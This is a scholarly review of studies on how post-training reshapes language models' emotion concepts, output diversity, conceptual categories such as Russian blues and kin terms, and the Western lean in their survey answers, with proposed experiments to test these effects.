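Raters who want a supportive assistant may well prefer answers that name the user's feelings and offer reassurance. Preference tuning would then make such answers more common. This could plausibly give the model's answers in other languages an English style, especially if most raters read only English. It could also cause norm errors, for example by teaching the model to expect strong feelings where many people would report none. Preference tuning is less likely to change which emotions a word such as *ænduh* covers, because raters have little reason to prefer the English range. Translated training examples are more likely to change that.

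The evidence on emotion concepts is consistent with a small effect, at least in English. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar et al., 2026) found representations of emotion concepts inside Claude Sonnet 4.5. *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning* (Hollowell, 2026) applied the same method to base and tuned versions of Gemma 2 in three sizes. Hollowell ran each model on stories about 171 emotions and averaged its internal activity for each emotion.

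The arrangement of the emotions barely changed after tuning. Its main dimension correlated with human valence ratings at 0.71 to 0.72 in the base models and 0.76 to 0.78 in the tuned ones, a smaller change than the 0.15 Hollowell had set in advance as meaningful. Hollowell's earlier paper, *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026), notes that Sofroniew and colleagues also found that post-training largely preserved activity patterns, with some consistent shifts. But valence is common to nearly all languages, so a model could preserve it while losing distinctions that only some languages make.

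*Too Categorical to be Human* (2026) tested emotion concepts by comparing models' answers with those of 72 people in the United States. Both groups rated 270 situations on 17 questions, such as how pleasant each situation was or how much effort it required. The models' ratings varied less within each emotion than people's did, and differed more between emotions. Telling a model to answer as someone of a particular nationality left this pattern essentially unchanged.

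The researchers then followed Olmo 3 7B through six checkpoints. Variation within each emotion was already low during pretraining. The gaps between emotions grew most in a later stage of base-model training that used reasoning-heavy text. Post-training did not meaningfully change either measure, though it made the model more decisive about its final answers. This is the closest test of how post-training affects emotion concepts, but it covers only one small model in English.

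Other comparisons suggest that the effect of post-training depends on the model family. In *Whether, Not Which* (2026), an instruction-tuned Llama model's internal activity grouped texts by emotion more clearly than the base model's did, while a tuned Gemma model's grouped them less clearly than its base model's. *Whose Norms?* (2026) examined conflicts between cultural norms and personal preferences. Tuned Llama and Qwen models gave more weight to preferences than their base versions did, while tuned DeepSeek and Mistral models followed norms more closely. Post-training can therefore change how closely a model follows norms, but it doesn't always push the model toward the individualism often associated with the West.

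*Gemma Needs Help* (2026) provides the clearest sign that post-training can change emotional style. It compared base and tuned models from the Gemma, OLMo and Qwen families by giving each model the beginning of a reply and measuring the emotion in what it wrote next. The three base models were similarly prone to expressing distress, but post-training increased this tendency in Gemma. The study didn't compare languages.

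No published study seems to have tested whether tuning for warmth causes any of the three failures in other languages. Researchers could test this with the same method. They could start a reply to a Japanese user's bad news, let the base and tuned models finish it, and ask Japanese speakers which version sounds like something a person would write. They would need to repeat this in English with American readers, because they might also find the tuned model too warm.

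## Does post-training reduce the variety of concepts a model can express?

Post-training usually makes a model's answers to the same question more alike. In English, preference tuning made simulated people differ slightly less in their color associations and similarity judgments. Neither result shows that models lose the categories of other languages. An experiment on values provides the best evidence that training can make a model lose access to a perspective it once handled well.

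### Individuals and cultures

Russian divides blue into *goluboj* (light blue) and *sinij* (dark blue), and Russian speakers disagree about which name fits borderline color chips. A model that always gives the most common name for a borderline chip no longer reflects that disagreement, but it can still divide blue as Russian does. A model that called every blue chip *goluboj* half the time and *sinij* half the time would give more varied answers, but it would have no boundary between the two blues.

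A loss of variety among individuals is only indirect evidence of a loss of variety among cultures. The two can occur together because preference tuning amplifies majority preferences, so it can erase a dialect's usage. But when the language of the prompt already identifies the group, the most common answer usually follows that group's categories.

### Simulated people and their color associations

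Murthy and colleagues based their first test on an earlier experiment in which people in the United States saw 199 words, such as *chalk* and *obligation*, and chose the color they most associated with each from 88 chips. Everyone did this twice. The researchers asked models with 7 billion parameters to give the color they associated with each word as a hex code, also twice per word.

To simulate 150 people, the researchers put a different text before each question. Some texts described an American of a given race, gender, age, hometown and job. Others were unrelated sentences from Wikipedia, either intact or with their words scrambled. In a separate condition, they raised the temperature setting, which makes a model's choice of words more random.

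For each word, they calculated:

score = average over people of |D_own − D_others| / √2

- **D_own** is the distance between the two colors that one person chose.
- **D_others** is the average distance between different people's choices.

Both use the CIELAB color space. If a person's two choices for *chalk* are 5 units apart, but different people's choices are typically 30 apart, that person contributes (30 − 5)/√2, or about 18, to the score. If everyone always picks the same white, the score is 0.

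Randomness alone can also raise this score. Suppose everyone chooses twice between two colors that are 40 units apart, flipping a coin each time. Half the people will pick the same color twice, so their choices are 0 units apart, and half will pick both colors, so theirs are 40 apart. The average distance between different people's choices is 20. Each person's own distance therefore differs from that average by 20, and the score is about 14, although nobody has a preference. The evidence of real differences is better for the human participants, because each person's two choices were generally closer together than the choices of different people.

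People scored 15.82 for diversity, and every model scored lower. Preference tuning lowered the models' scores by an average of 0.495, a statistically significant but small drop equal to about 3% of the human score. The drop could mean that the tuned models gave steadier answers, not that they represented fewer kinds of people. Unrelated and scrambled sentences raised diversity scores more than descriptions of people did, which suggests that the score partly measures noise.

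The second test used questions such as "Which is more similar to a finch, a whale or a penguin?" about ten animals and ten American politicians. A statistical clustering method estimated the probability that a population holds more than one concept of each word. Among people, the probability was 0.43 for animals and 0.69 for politicians. Most models scored lower, and preference tuning reduced the probability by 0.079. Unlike people, the models showed no clear increase in variety from animals to politicians. The models' answers did vary, since two simulated people agreed no more often than two real people did, but the variation rarely formed distinct concepts.

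The Gemma pair was an exception in both the color test and the similarity judgments. In the color test, its preference-tuned version was no less diverse than its counterpart when the researchers varied the temperature.

The study provides less evidence about post-training as a whole than its title suggests. Murthy and colleagues dropped Llama and Tulu from the color results because the models gave too many invalid answers, which left only three complete pairs. They also dropped Llama, the only base model in the study, from the similarity results, so both results compare models that had already gone through some post-training.

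The researchers also caution that they tested only small models, in English, and compared them with data from people in the United States or collected by American researchers. A wider sample might change what counts as human-like. For *skin*, the American participants mostly chose lighter tones, while some models, including both versions in one pair, gave a broader range.

Some differences from human concepts begin before post-training. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 40 models with classic ratings of 1,049 items in English categories such as *bird* and *furniture*. The models' internal representations grouped the items roughly as people did, but poorly matched people's ratings of typicality (people consider a robin a better example of a bird than a penguin). In OLMo 7B, most of the grouping had formed by step 100,000 of the 557,000 pretraining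 steps examined.

Shani and colleagues also report that models' categories are more compact than people's. That comparison favors the models because the clustering method minimizes the same spread that the score penalizes.

### Which stage makes answers more alike?

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) follows Olmo 3 7B through three kinds of post-training. The Think version learned to reason from about 2.3 million examples generated by two other models. The Instruct version used examples from more sources. The RL-Zero versions used reinforcement learning without prior instruction or preference tuning.

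The researchers collected 16 answers to each prompt and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The table shows the average change in this diversity over 15 tasks, as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

| Version | Instruction tuning | Preference tuning | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
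| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

In both full versions, the largest loss came during instruction tuning, before training used any rater's preferences. Preference tuning mattered much more for Instruct, which still had variety to lose. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference to the training examples, since answers from only two models cover a narrow range. That is plausible, but Instruct's instruction tuning started from the Think version's instruction-tuned checkpoint. Its 38% loss was measured after some variety had returned, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the examples.

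RL-Zero kept nearly all the base model's variety, but its versions solved 50% to 61% of a set of school mathematics problems on the first try, compared with 93% for Think.

Answers can become more alike in meaning without using fewer different words. In story writing, a measure of varied wording rose from 0.23 in the base model to 0.80 in Think, while variety of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Counting different words would have missed this narrowing. A drop in variety of meaning therefore doesn't show that a model uses fewer color or kin terms.

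Some of the lost variety was wrong answers, so the researchers repeated the measurement on correct answers alone. They found that 83% of the loss remained on an instruction-following test, compared with roughly 60% in mathematics and under 10% on one programming test.

Think lost even more diversity on questions without a correct answer, where no such check is possible. Its diversity fell by 78% on PRISM, a set of conversations that includes contested topics. Karouzos and colleagues stress that they can't tell which perspectives disappeared, or whether any did. They also didn't compare languages.

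*Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) found that answers varied more when models reasoned in languages whose internal representations were farther from those of English. Some training methods deliberately bring other languages' representations closer to English, but the study leaves open whether this makes answers in those languages less varied.

### Many answers in one

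A tuned model may give similar answers each time because every answer already covers several views. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (Lake, Choi and Durrett, 2024) argues this by comparing the base and chat versions of Llama 2 7B. The comparison used five answers to each of 434 questions on controversial topics and 50 open-ended questions.

On the controversial questions, the similarity among a model's five answers rose from 0.17 to 0.36 after tuning, on a scale from 0 to 1. The answers also became about 11 times as long. The base model's answers were mostly arguments for either yes or no, while the tuned model's answers more often covered both sides. Information found only in the base model's answers was usually unhelpful.

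The evidence comes only from small models and two sets of English questions. GPT-4 also judged which answers were helpful, and it may favor the same kinds of answers as the tuned model. The argument is still convincing for long answers about disputed questions, but less so for naming, because many tasks allow only one word.

| Request | What speakers would say | Could one answer preserve the variety? |
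|---|---|---|
| Explain the Hindi words for "uncle" | At least five different words | Yes, by listing them |
| Write a Hindi birthday message to a father's elder brother | *Tau*, or a respectful form of it | There is little variety to preserve |
| Translate "my uncle is coming" into Hindi | It depends on the uncle | Yes in a chat, but not in a finished letter |
| Name a borderline blue chip in one Russian word | Some say *goluboj*, others *sinij* | No, only repeated answers could show the split |

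In the second row, a base model that writes *tau* only 70% of the time is making mistakes, and tuning should remove that variation. In the last row, both words are correct. A single user loses little if the model always gives the more common one. But a researcher who uses the model to simulate Russian speakers would see less variation than there is among real speakers, and a model that answers millions of people might make the less common usage even rarer.

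Murthy and colleagues asked models for one color or one of two choices, so longer answers can't explain the drop in variety they found. Fewer odd answers could explain part of it.

Lake and colleagues also tried to make the base model imitate the tuned one. When they gave it examples and a short summary of what to say, its closest answers to the open-ended questions were almost as similar to the tuned model's answers (0.33) as the tuned model's answers were to one another (0.34). The base model could therefore already produce much of the tuned behavior. This doesn't show that a tuned model can still do everything its base version could.

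### Training a model toward one side

Dierking and colleagues tested whether training toward one perspective makes the opposite one harder to elicit. They used 2,953 questions about everyday decisions, based on six dimensions that the Dutch psychologist Geert Hofstede proposed for comparing cultures. One dimension concerns authority, for example whether to defend your view or defer to a team leader's judgment when you disagree. Both choices are reasonable, and each represents one end of the dimension.

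The researchers trained a separate copy of each model toward each end, which gave 12 runs per model. They then tested the models on questions left out of training, which included every question about work and family.

- **Default:** Which action does the model choose when the prompt names no perspective?
- **Steerability:** Does it follow a stated principle, such as deferring to leaders, when told to? A question counts only if the model follows both ends.
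- **Recognition:** Can it say which action matches the principle, whatever it would choose itself? Again, it has to get both ends right.

The table shows the averages for Llama 3.1. The last column gives the results after a repair described below.

| Result | Before training | After one-sided training | After recognition training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses the trained side by default | 50% | 100% | 90% |
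| Follows both sides when told | 88% | 0.9% | 95% |
| Recognizes both sides | 76% | 11% | 94% |

The models in the middle column had learned from example answers, as in instruction tuning. DPO also let the researchers vary the strength of training. GPT-4.1 mini chose the trained side almost every time at every strength, but its steerability stayed above 80% at the weakest setting and fell below 25% at the strongest. A model can therefore have a very narrow default and still respond differently when asked.

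The loss was much smaller in free writing. The researchers removed the two options, and another model rated each answer from 1 to 7, where 4 is neutral and 7 fully supports the requested side. When told to argue against the side it was trained to favor, Llama scored 6.3 before training and 5.1 afterward. After training, it no longer chose the opposing action from a list, but on average it could still argue for that action. This is the opposite of the gap in kin terms, where models often chose the right word from a list but didn't write it.

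These conditions were deliberately extreme. Every example favored the same side, while developers normally combine many goals. The results also come from only one training run per setting. But Dierking and colleagues cite a study by Sorensen and others in which released instruction-tuned models were less steerable than their base versions across a wide range of tasks.

### Had the models forgotten the other side?

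A model might fail to follow an instruction because it refuses or because it can't tell what the instruction calls for. The recognition test distinguishes between these causes. Recognition also failed on most questions where steering failed, so refusal explained only a small share of the failures.

But a model can fail this test without having lost the concept. Guessing would get both ends right about a quarter of the time, and the trained Llama models did so only 11% of the time, so they must often have chosen the trained action whichever principle the question described. They may have learned to do this for any two-option question in this layout, which would explain why they could still argue for the other side in free writing.

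A smaller experiment with American survey questions also weakens the case for a link between recognition and steerability. The researchers trained Llama toward the majority views of one group, such as very liberal Democrats or very conservative Republicans. On political questions, steerability fell from 46% to 31%, while recognition rose from 13% to 33%.

To restore steerability, the researchers trained the models that had lost it using only recognition questions, which asked them to match actions to principles for both ends. As the last column of the table shows, steerability returned after relatively little training, and most models kept their trained default, though in one run the default fell to 35%.

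The recognition and steering prompts had similar wording, so some of the improvement may come from practice with that kind of question. But the models also became better at arguing for either side in free writing, with an average score of 6.6. Some of them gave fewer usable answers, and in one run only 21% were valid.

This is encouraging for conceptual categories. If a model had stopped using *goluboj* by default and ignored requests to use it, a little training in matching words to shades might be enough for the model to use the word on request again, even if its default stayed the same.

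### Setting the mix of perspectives in advance

Dierking and colleagues also propose a way to prevent a narrow default. The developer chooses how often each perspective should appear, for example half the time for each of two perspectives, and training adds a penalty to the usual RLHF objective when the model departs from that target.

For two perspectives, the mathematics gives a simple result:

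new odds = (odds after ordinary RLHF)^(1 − α) × (target odds)^α

Here α runs from 0 to 1 and increases with the weight of the new penalty. If ordinary RLHF would make one perspective appear 99% of the time and the target is an even split, that perspective's share falls to 91% at α = 0.5 and to 61% at α = 0.9. The relative frequencies of answers within each perspective stay as ordinary RLHF would have made them. In theory, the method therefore changes only the distinctions it targets, whereas Soft Preference Learning flattens all the starting model's odds.

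The practical version, stance-distribution matching, uses one language model to identify which prompts involve the chosen value and another to rate each answer on the seven-point scale. Training then pools the ratings from all the relevant prompts and compares them with the target.

The researchers tried this twice with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. In one run, they rewarded answers that favored competitive achievement while asking for a mix of attitudes to authority. The share of questions on which the model favored achievement rose from 43% to 97%, while the divergence between its answers about authority and the target mix fell from 0.58 to 0.24. In the second run, divergence fell proportionally less, from 1.12 to 0.67, partly because many questions involved both the rewarded value and the one meant to stay mixed. The researchers didn't test whether the method also preserves steerability.

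The pooled target would be risky for kin terms, because a model could meet a target of half *tau* (a father's elder brother) and half *chacha* (a father's younger brother) while using each word for the wrong uncle. It would suit borderline cases better, such as a color chip that Russian speakers name in two ways.

### The same experiment with color and kin terms

Hofstede's dimensions concern values, so the test measures which actions a model prefers and doesn't show how it sorts things into conceptual categories. Hofstede derived the dimensions from differences between countries, and Dierking and colleagues note that values are organized somewhat differently among individuals. They treat the questions as six kinds of choice and don't claim to measure any nation's culture.

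The design would still work for categories. Researchers could take a model that handles a distinction well, train it to drop the distinction, and repeat the three tests at each checkpoint.

| Step | Russian blues | Korean kin terms |
|---|---|---|
| One-sided training | Use *sinij* for every blue | Use the neutral *hyŏngje* for every brother |
| Default | Name a new chip or describe a pale sky | Complete a woman's note about her elder brother |
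| Steerability | "Use separate words for light and dark blue" | "Use the word a Korean woman would use" |
| Recognition | Choose which of two sets of labels separates light from dark blue | Choose which of two sentences fits a woman speaking about her elder brother |
| Repair | Train only on matching labels to shades | Train only on matching terms to relationships |

Researchers should give other copies of the model the same amount of training on unrelated examples, to measure how much any extra training disturbs the distinction. They could also check whether the effect spreads beyond color. If a model that had learned to merge the two blues also stopped separating elder from younger brothers, that would suggest the training had taught it to use general words everywhere, rather than only for blue.

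A positive result would show that training can suppress a category, but not that ordinary post-training does. To test that, researchers would have to replace the one-sided examples with ordinary English instruction and preference data, then run the same tests in Russian and Korean.

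## How much of the Western lean is there before post-training?

An assistant's lean toward English, or toward the West, may come from pretraining. About 90% of Llama 2's pretraining text was in English and 0.13% in Chinese. If such a mixture determines a model's habits, post-training may only reveal them by getting the model to answer questions that its base version handled badly. The drop in cultural content that Sahu and colleagues found in post-training data would then matter less than it seems.

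If this explanation is right, a base model's internal activity should already favor English, and tuning should not change which society's opinions its answers resemble. The evidence supports the first prediction fairly well, but the second is doubtful because tuned models' answers match Americans' more closely than their base versions' answers did.

### How researchers read the middle layers

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers, and each layer updates a long list of numbers. After the last layer, the model scores every token in its vocabulary by comparing this list with one stored for that token, then turns the scores into probabilities. The logit lens applies this last step to the numbers from a middle layer, which shows the word the model would produce if it stopped there.

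Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, used the logit lens on Llama 2 models of three sizes. One task was to translate single words, for example French *fleur* ("flower") into Chinese *huā*. The lens showed three phases across the 80 layers of the largest model.

- **Layers 1–40:** The probabilities were spread almost evenly over the vocabulary of 32,000 tokens.
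- **Layers 41–70:** The right meaning appeared, mostly as the English word *flower*.
- **Layers 71–80:** The Chinese word took over.

The prompt contained no English, so the English word came from the model. Wendler and colleagues suggest that the middle layers represent concepts, and that English words lie closer to those concepts because the model was trained on so much English. If so, the model may not have translated the French into English first.

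A toy model with three numbers shows how this could work. The numbers stand for the idea of a flower, the language (positive for English, negative for Chinese) and other information. The stored list for *flower* is (2, 1, 0) and the one for *huā* is (1, −1, 0). We get a word's score by multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results.

| Layer | The model's numbers | Score for *flower* | Score for *huā* | What the lens shows |
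|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle | (3, 0, 5) | 6 | 3 | *flower*, 95% |
| Last | (3, −4, 0) | 2 | 7 | *huā*, 99% |

The middle layer's language number is 0, so nothing in it is specifically English. The lens still shows *flower* because the English word is more strongly linked to the idea. The 5 affects neither score, so the lens can't detect it, although later layers may use it.

That blind spot matters for conceptual categories. Suppose a model is about to write Hungarian *báty* ("elder brother") and the lens shows *brother* in the middle layers. The brother's age could still be in the part the lens doesn't show. If the model reliably writes *báty* and never *öcs* ("younger brother"), it must have kept the age somewhere.

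The test words also give little evidence about distinctions that English lacks. Wendler and colleagues chose Chinese words with a one-token English translation so that they could read off the probabilities of both words. *Flower* and *huā* mean much the same thing, so a model could pass through one on the way to the other without losing any meaning.

### English words or shared concepts?

Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, extended the method from single words to whole sentences. They had four models write 720 sentences each and checked whether the English equivalent of each word appeared in earlier layers. It did for 71% of Mandarin words in Gemma 2 27B, 69% in Mixtral 8x22B, 55% in Llama 3.1 70B and 41% in Aya 23 35B, the model trained on the most languages. Nouns and verbs often appeared in English first, while grammatical words such as French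 *le* and *du* rarely did in Llama and Aya.

Schut and colleagues also changed the models' internal activity. To make a model write about animals, for example, they added a pattern of activity computed from sentences about animals. Patterns computed from English sentences generally worked better than patterns from the language the model was writing in. They conclude that the models choose their content words in an English-centered space. However, a model that has seen more English may yield cleaner patterns from English sentences, which could give the same result even if the model doesn't choose its words in such a space.

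The strongest evidence for shared concepts comes from grammar. *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) used sparse autoencoders, which break a layer's activity into many separate features, to study Llama 3 8B and Aya 23 8B. For each grammatical concept, such as plural or past tense, the researchers identified the 32 features that most influenced its detection in up to 23 languages. As many as half of these features were the same from one language to another. When they removed the quarter of them shared most widely, Llama's average detection accuracy fell to 64%. Removing four times as many shared features lowered it only to 61%.

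One feature was among the most influential in all 15 languages with grammatical gender, so a model trained mostly on English can develop a shared representation of a distinction that English barely makes outside pronouns such as *he* and *she*. It could conceivably do the same for a sibling's age or for the two Russian blues, but Brinkmann and colleagues studied only grammar. They accept that the shared concepts are probably biased toward English, so their view is quite close to that of Wendler and colleagues.

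How English a model's middle layer looks depends partly on the method used to examine it. *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut, 2026) applied three methods to the same internal activity.

| Method | What it asks | What it tends to show |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | Which words would this activity produce now? | The most English |
| Tuned lens | Which words would it produce after a learned correction for the remaining layers? | Mostly the language of the task |
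| Clustering | Which language's typical activity does it most resemble? | More of the task's language and less English |

None of the three methods is fully reliable. The tuned lens is trained to predict the model's final output, so it may hide a real intermediate step in English. A language's script, or how the model splits its words into tokens, can distort the clustering results. The methods' results differed especially widely for Llama 3.1, which looked strongly English through the logit lens but not in the clustering.

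Other study design choices can also make English look central. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) found that widely used languages had internal activity more similar to that of English. But it used English as the reference for every comparison, so this doesn't show that English is central. French activity might be just as close to Spanish. *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) is more direct evidence of an English default, because two methods agreed. When the task went from English into Nynorsk, a written form of Norwegian, the probability of common English function words rose from 1% at layer 16 to 47% at layer 22, then fell to 3% by layer 33. However, starting from English may have contributed to the rise.

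Together, these studies make it likely that pretraining leaves many models with concepts that English words fit best. The effect is weaker in models trained on more languages. In Bayazit and colleagues' comparison, the multilingual model Apertus showed little English in its late layers both before and after instruction tuning, so post-training had not obviously introduced it there.

None of the studies shows that English *distinctions* replace those of other languages. Loyola and colleagues' color results even suggest that the patterns for different languages grow less alike toward the last layer. A direct test would be to record a model's activity just before it writes the Hungarian word *báty* (older brother) or *öcs* (younger brother), and check whether the brother's relative age is as easy to recover from the middle layers as his sex, which English also encodes.

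### Opinions before and after tuning

In *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, Ryan, Held and Yang (2024) followed nine models through instruction and preference tuning. The models were all built on Llama 2 7B or Mistral 7B. For each of 245 survey questions that people in seven countries had answered, they compared the probabilities a model gave to the possible answers with the shares of people who chose them. They scored the match as 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are, so identical sets score 1.

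The table shows how much more closely Llama 2 agreed with Americans than with people in three other countries.

| Compared with | Base model | Chat model |
|---|---|---|
| Jordan | 0.3 points | 4.5 points |
| China | 1.4 points | 3.1 points |
| Nigeria | −2.5 points | 3.5 points |

Every base model's answers agreed more with Nigerians' answers than with Americans', while every tuned model's answers agreed more with Americans'. Agreement with Germans and Australians relative to Americans did not change significantly. These results are good evidence that a Western lean in survey answers can appear during post-training.

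If a model resembles a different country after tuning, that doesn't quite settle whether tuning created the lean or revealed it, because the resemblance can change while the model's most likely answer stays the same. Suppose 50% of people in country A answer "yes" to a question, and 80% in country B. A base model gives "yes" a probability of 55%, and tuning raises this to 90%. The model was closer to country A before tuning and is closer to country B afterward, but "yes" was its most likely answer both times.

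| Model | Probability of "yes" | Agreement with A | Agreement with B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 55% | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Tuned | 90% | 0.85 | 0.99 |

The model favored "yes" throughout, but it moved from country A to country B because it became more decisive. Preference tuning often makes models more decisive. This raises a similar doubt about political lean. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) cites research by Rozado in which chat models leaned left on political tests while their base versions were comparatively neutral, but a base model that answered almost at random would also look neutral. Researchers could distinguish a change in lean from an increase in decisiveness by reporting how often the favored answer changes, as well as how the probabilities change.

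Another experiment by Ryan and colleagues supports the pretraining explanation. They used the reward model that had trained the assistant Starling to score answers to 554 questions, such as which country has the best flag. The reward model's ranking of countries had a correlation of 0.93 with Americans' views in a 2017 Gallup poll. But Starling's own ranking did not shift to match the reward model's and stayed close to those of other models built on Mistral. The rankings of models built on Llama 2 also resembled one another.

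The researchers attribute this to preference tuning containing few questions of this kind, so the reward model's scores on them had little influence. The same should be true of the boundary between two blues, which raters seldom have a reason to judge. For categories that the post-training data rarely covers, the base model probably predicts the finished assistant's behavior better than the reward model does.

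Tuning can also favor one group while helping everyone, so a growing gap between groups is not a sign that tuning erased information about the group that gained less. Ryan and colleagues gave models transcripts of a word-guessing game played by American, Indian and Nigerian speakers of English. Mistral's base version found the secret word about 8% of the time for all three groups. After instruction tuning, one tuned version's accuracy rose by 29 percentage points for Americans, 20 for Nigerians and 15 for Indians. Reading comprehension also improved in most of the nine languages tested, even though English made up 87% of one model's tuning data and nearly all of another's.

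### Tuning doesn't move every model the same way

*Whose Norms?* tests whether models choose personal preferences or cultural norms when the two conflict. In a typical question, a guest in India wants to start eating while the food is hot, but local custom is to wait for the host. Tuning moved Llama and Qwen toward personal preferences, and DeepSeek and Mistral toward cultural norms. This split suggests that the base models didn't all have the same hidden Western lean, since tuning should have revealed a shared lean in all of them.

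The researchers compared how the developers describe their models. Meta says it trained Llama to be helpful and safe, which might teach the model to respect a person's stated wish. The descriptions of the Mistral and DeepSeek models mention little beyond instruction tuning. This could plausibly explain the difference, but the researchers had no access to the full training data and call the comparison exploratory.

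In their survey of 200 people, participants agreed least about situations in their own country, which is a reason not to treat a country as having one view. A model's answer that allows the hungry guest to start eating may be closer to many Indians' views than one that requires following the custom.

Ziaei (2026), in *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, measured this loss of disagreement at each stage. Models answered six questions from the World Values Survey as respondents from twelve countries. Each prompt described a real respondent's age, sex, country, religion and general outlook in about 60 words. Ziaei then divided the standard deviation of the model's answers by that of the real answers, so a ratio of 1 means the model's answers varied as much as people's did.

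| Checkpoint of Llama 3.1 70B | Spread compared with people | Answers that matched the respondent's |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1.22 | 50.3% |
| After instruction tuning | 0.59 | 51.2% |
| After preference tuning | 0.64 | 49.7% |
| After reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | 0.60 | 50.6% |

Instruction tuning halved the spread of the model's answers but hardly improved accuracy. Some of the lost spread was probably noise, because the base model's answers varied more than people's. None of the four checkpoints did better than always giving each question's most common answer, which would match 52.6% of the time.

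The loss was also uneven, with a gap opening during post-training between Western, industrialized countries and the others. When Ziaei trained the preference-tuned model further on survey answers, its accuracy rose to 57.9%, but its simulated Nigerians' answers had only 11% of the real spread, compared with 70% to 87% for the Western countries. The simulated Nigerians didn't necessarily answer like Americans, because a model can stereotype a country's answers without making them more Western.

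### Knowledge that tuned models withhold

An assistant may have learned what people in a country think and still not say it. In *How Safety Training Suppresses Cultural Knowledge in LLMs*, Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2026) asked 26 models 864 survey questions about values in 16 countries of the Middle East and North Africa, and paid particular attention to 29 on sensitive subjects, such as gender equality and attitudes to homosexuality.

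When a model declined to answer, the researchers looked at the probabilities it gave to the permitted answers. They used these to calculate an average answer and scored how well it matched the country's survey average, from 0 for the greatest possible disagreement to 1 for a perfect match. On the sensitive questions, these withheld answers scored 0.718, slightly better than the 0.690 for the answers the models gave openly. The researchers call this the alignment veto, because safety training seems to block an answer that the model has already formed.

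Comparing checkpoints suggests the same thing. In a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model, the refusal rate on sensitive questions rose from 9% after instruction tuning to 19% after preference tuning and 36% after reinforcement learning. The accuracy of the answers it gave rose from 0.60 to 0.67 in the first of these steps and then stayed there. If later training had been erasing cultural knowledge, accuracy should have fallen.

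The advantage of the withheld answers is small, and the comparison involves different questions, since models refuse some more than others. The advantage also disappeared on average across a wider set of 222 questions. On nine of the 29 questions, mostly about gender equality, the models answered readily but differed from the survey, so withholding doesn't explain every mismatch. Matching a survey only means describing a population accurately. Zahraei and colleagues take no position on whether an assistant should also express the majority's view as its own.

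The finding is a reason not to assume that a model has lost a conceptual category just because the category is missing from its answers. But models refuse because a subject is sensitive, and nobody trains them to avoid the word *goluboj* (Russian for "light blue"). If a tuned model stopped using the word, the cause would more likely be a general shift in its word choice than a learned refusal.

### Could the survey itself produce the lean?

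In *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, Nguyen and Ahmad (2026) tested how far we can trust a model's place on a map of cultural values. The Inglehart–Welzel map uses ten survey questions, on topics such as trust, national pride and the importance of God, to place countries on two axes, from survival to self-expression values and from traditional to secular values. An earlier study had placed five GPT models near English-speaking and Protestant European countries.

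Nguyen and Ahmad asked twelve finished models from American, European, Chinese and Saudi-Chinese developers the same ten questions. All ten models that could be placed were in the self-expression half of the map, and their average position was close to the one in the earlier study. The Western lean therefore appeared again, but the models' exact positions were not stable. A friendlier or more combative prompt moved one Mistral model by 2.4 units, about the distance between some countries on the map.

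To judge each answer, they calculated a noise-to-signal ratio:

ratio = (variation between repeats + variation between rewordings) / variation between models

Suppose a model's answers to one question typically vary by 0.3 points when the researchers repeat it and by 0.9 when they reword it, while different models differ by 1 point. The noise then adds up to 1.2 times the difference the researchers want to measure. Noise exceeded the difference between models in 49 of 117 combinations of model and question. Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its answer about homosexuality in 25 of 29 rewordings.

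Nguyen and Ahmad go further and argue that the Western lean comes less from training data than from the way researchers have given the survey to models. Their main evidence is that models built for other cultures did not move toward those cultures. Three Qwen models, trained heavily on Chinese text, stayed in the self-expression half. AceGPT, post-trained on Arabic text, did not move toward Arab countries.

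The AceGPT result is too weak to support that conclusion. AceGPT refused to answer the question about national pride, so it has no valid position on the map. Nguyen and Ahmad replaced the missing answer with the midpoint of the scale to get a rough position, which was nearest to East Asian and Eastern European countries, and warned readers against relying on it. They also didn't test the model AceGPT was built from, so even a reliable position far from the Arab countries would not show whether the Arabic training had moved AceGPT closer to them.

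The noise doesn't explain the lean either. Random errors would scatter the models across the map, but all ten landed in the same half. The ratio measures whether a question distinguishes the models from one another, not how far they are from people in a given country. If every model rated the importance of God at about 3 out of 10 and people in some country rated it at 9, the tiny differences between models would make the ratio high, but the gap between the models and that country would still be obvious.

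A consistent bias in the survey is a more plausible explanation. All the questions were in English, even for the Arabic and Chinese models, and the instructions allowed only a bare answer. Both the friendly and the combative prompts pushed the models, on average, further toward self-expression and secular values, so wording can create part of a lean. We can be reasonably confident that finished models lean Western when they answer surveys in English, but much less certain how far they lean and toward which country.

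*The American Ghost in the Machine* (Luther and Brown, 2025) gives further reason for caution about naming a country. It used a survey based on Hofstede's six dimensions to compare eight finished models with six countries. Five models were closest to the United States, but GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 were closest to Iran. Being closest to Iran means only that the other five countries were farther away, so it doesn't show that GPT-4 has Iranian values. Two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek were farther from China than from any other country. When told to answer as French people, all eight models ended up closer to the United States than to France.

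Neither of these studies included base models, so neither can show whether the lean came before post-training.

### From values to categories

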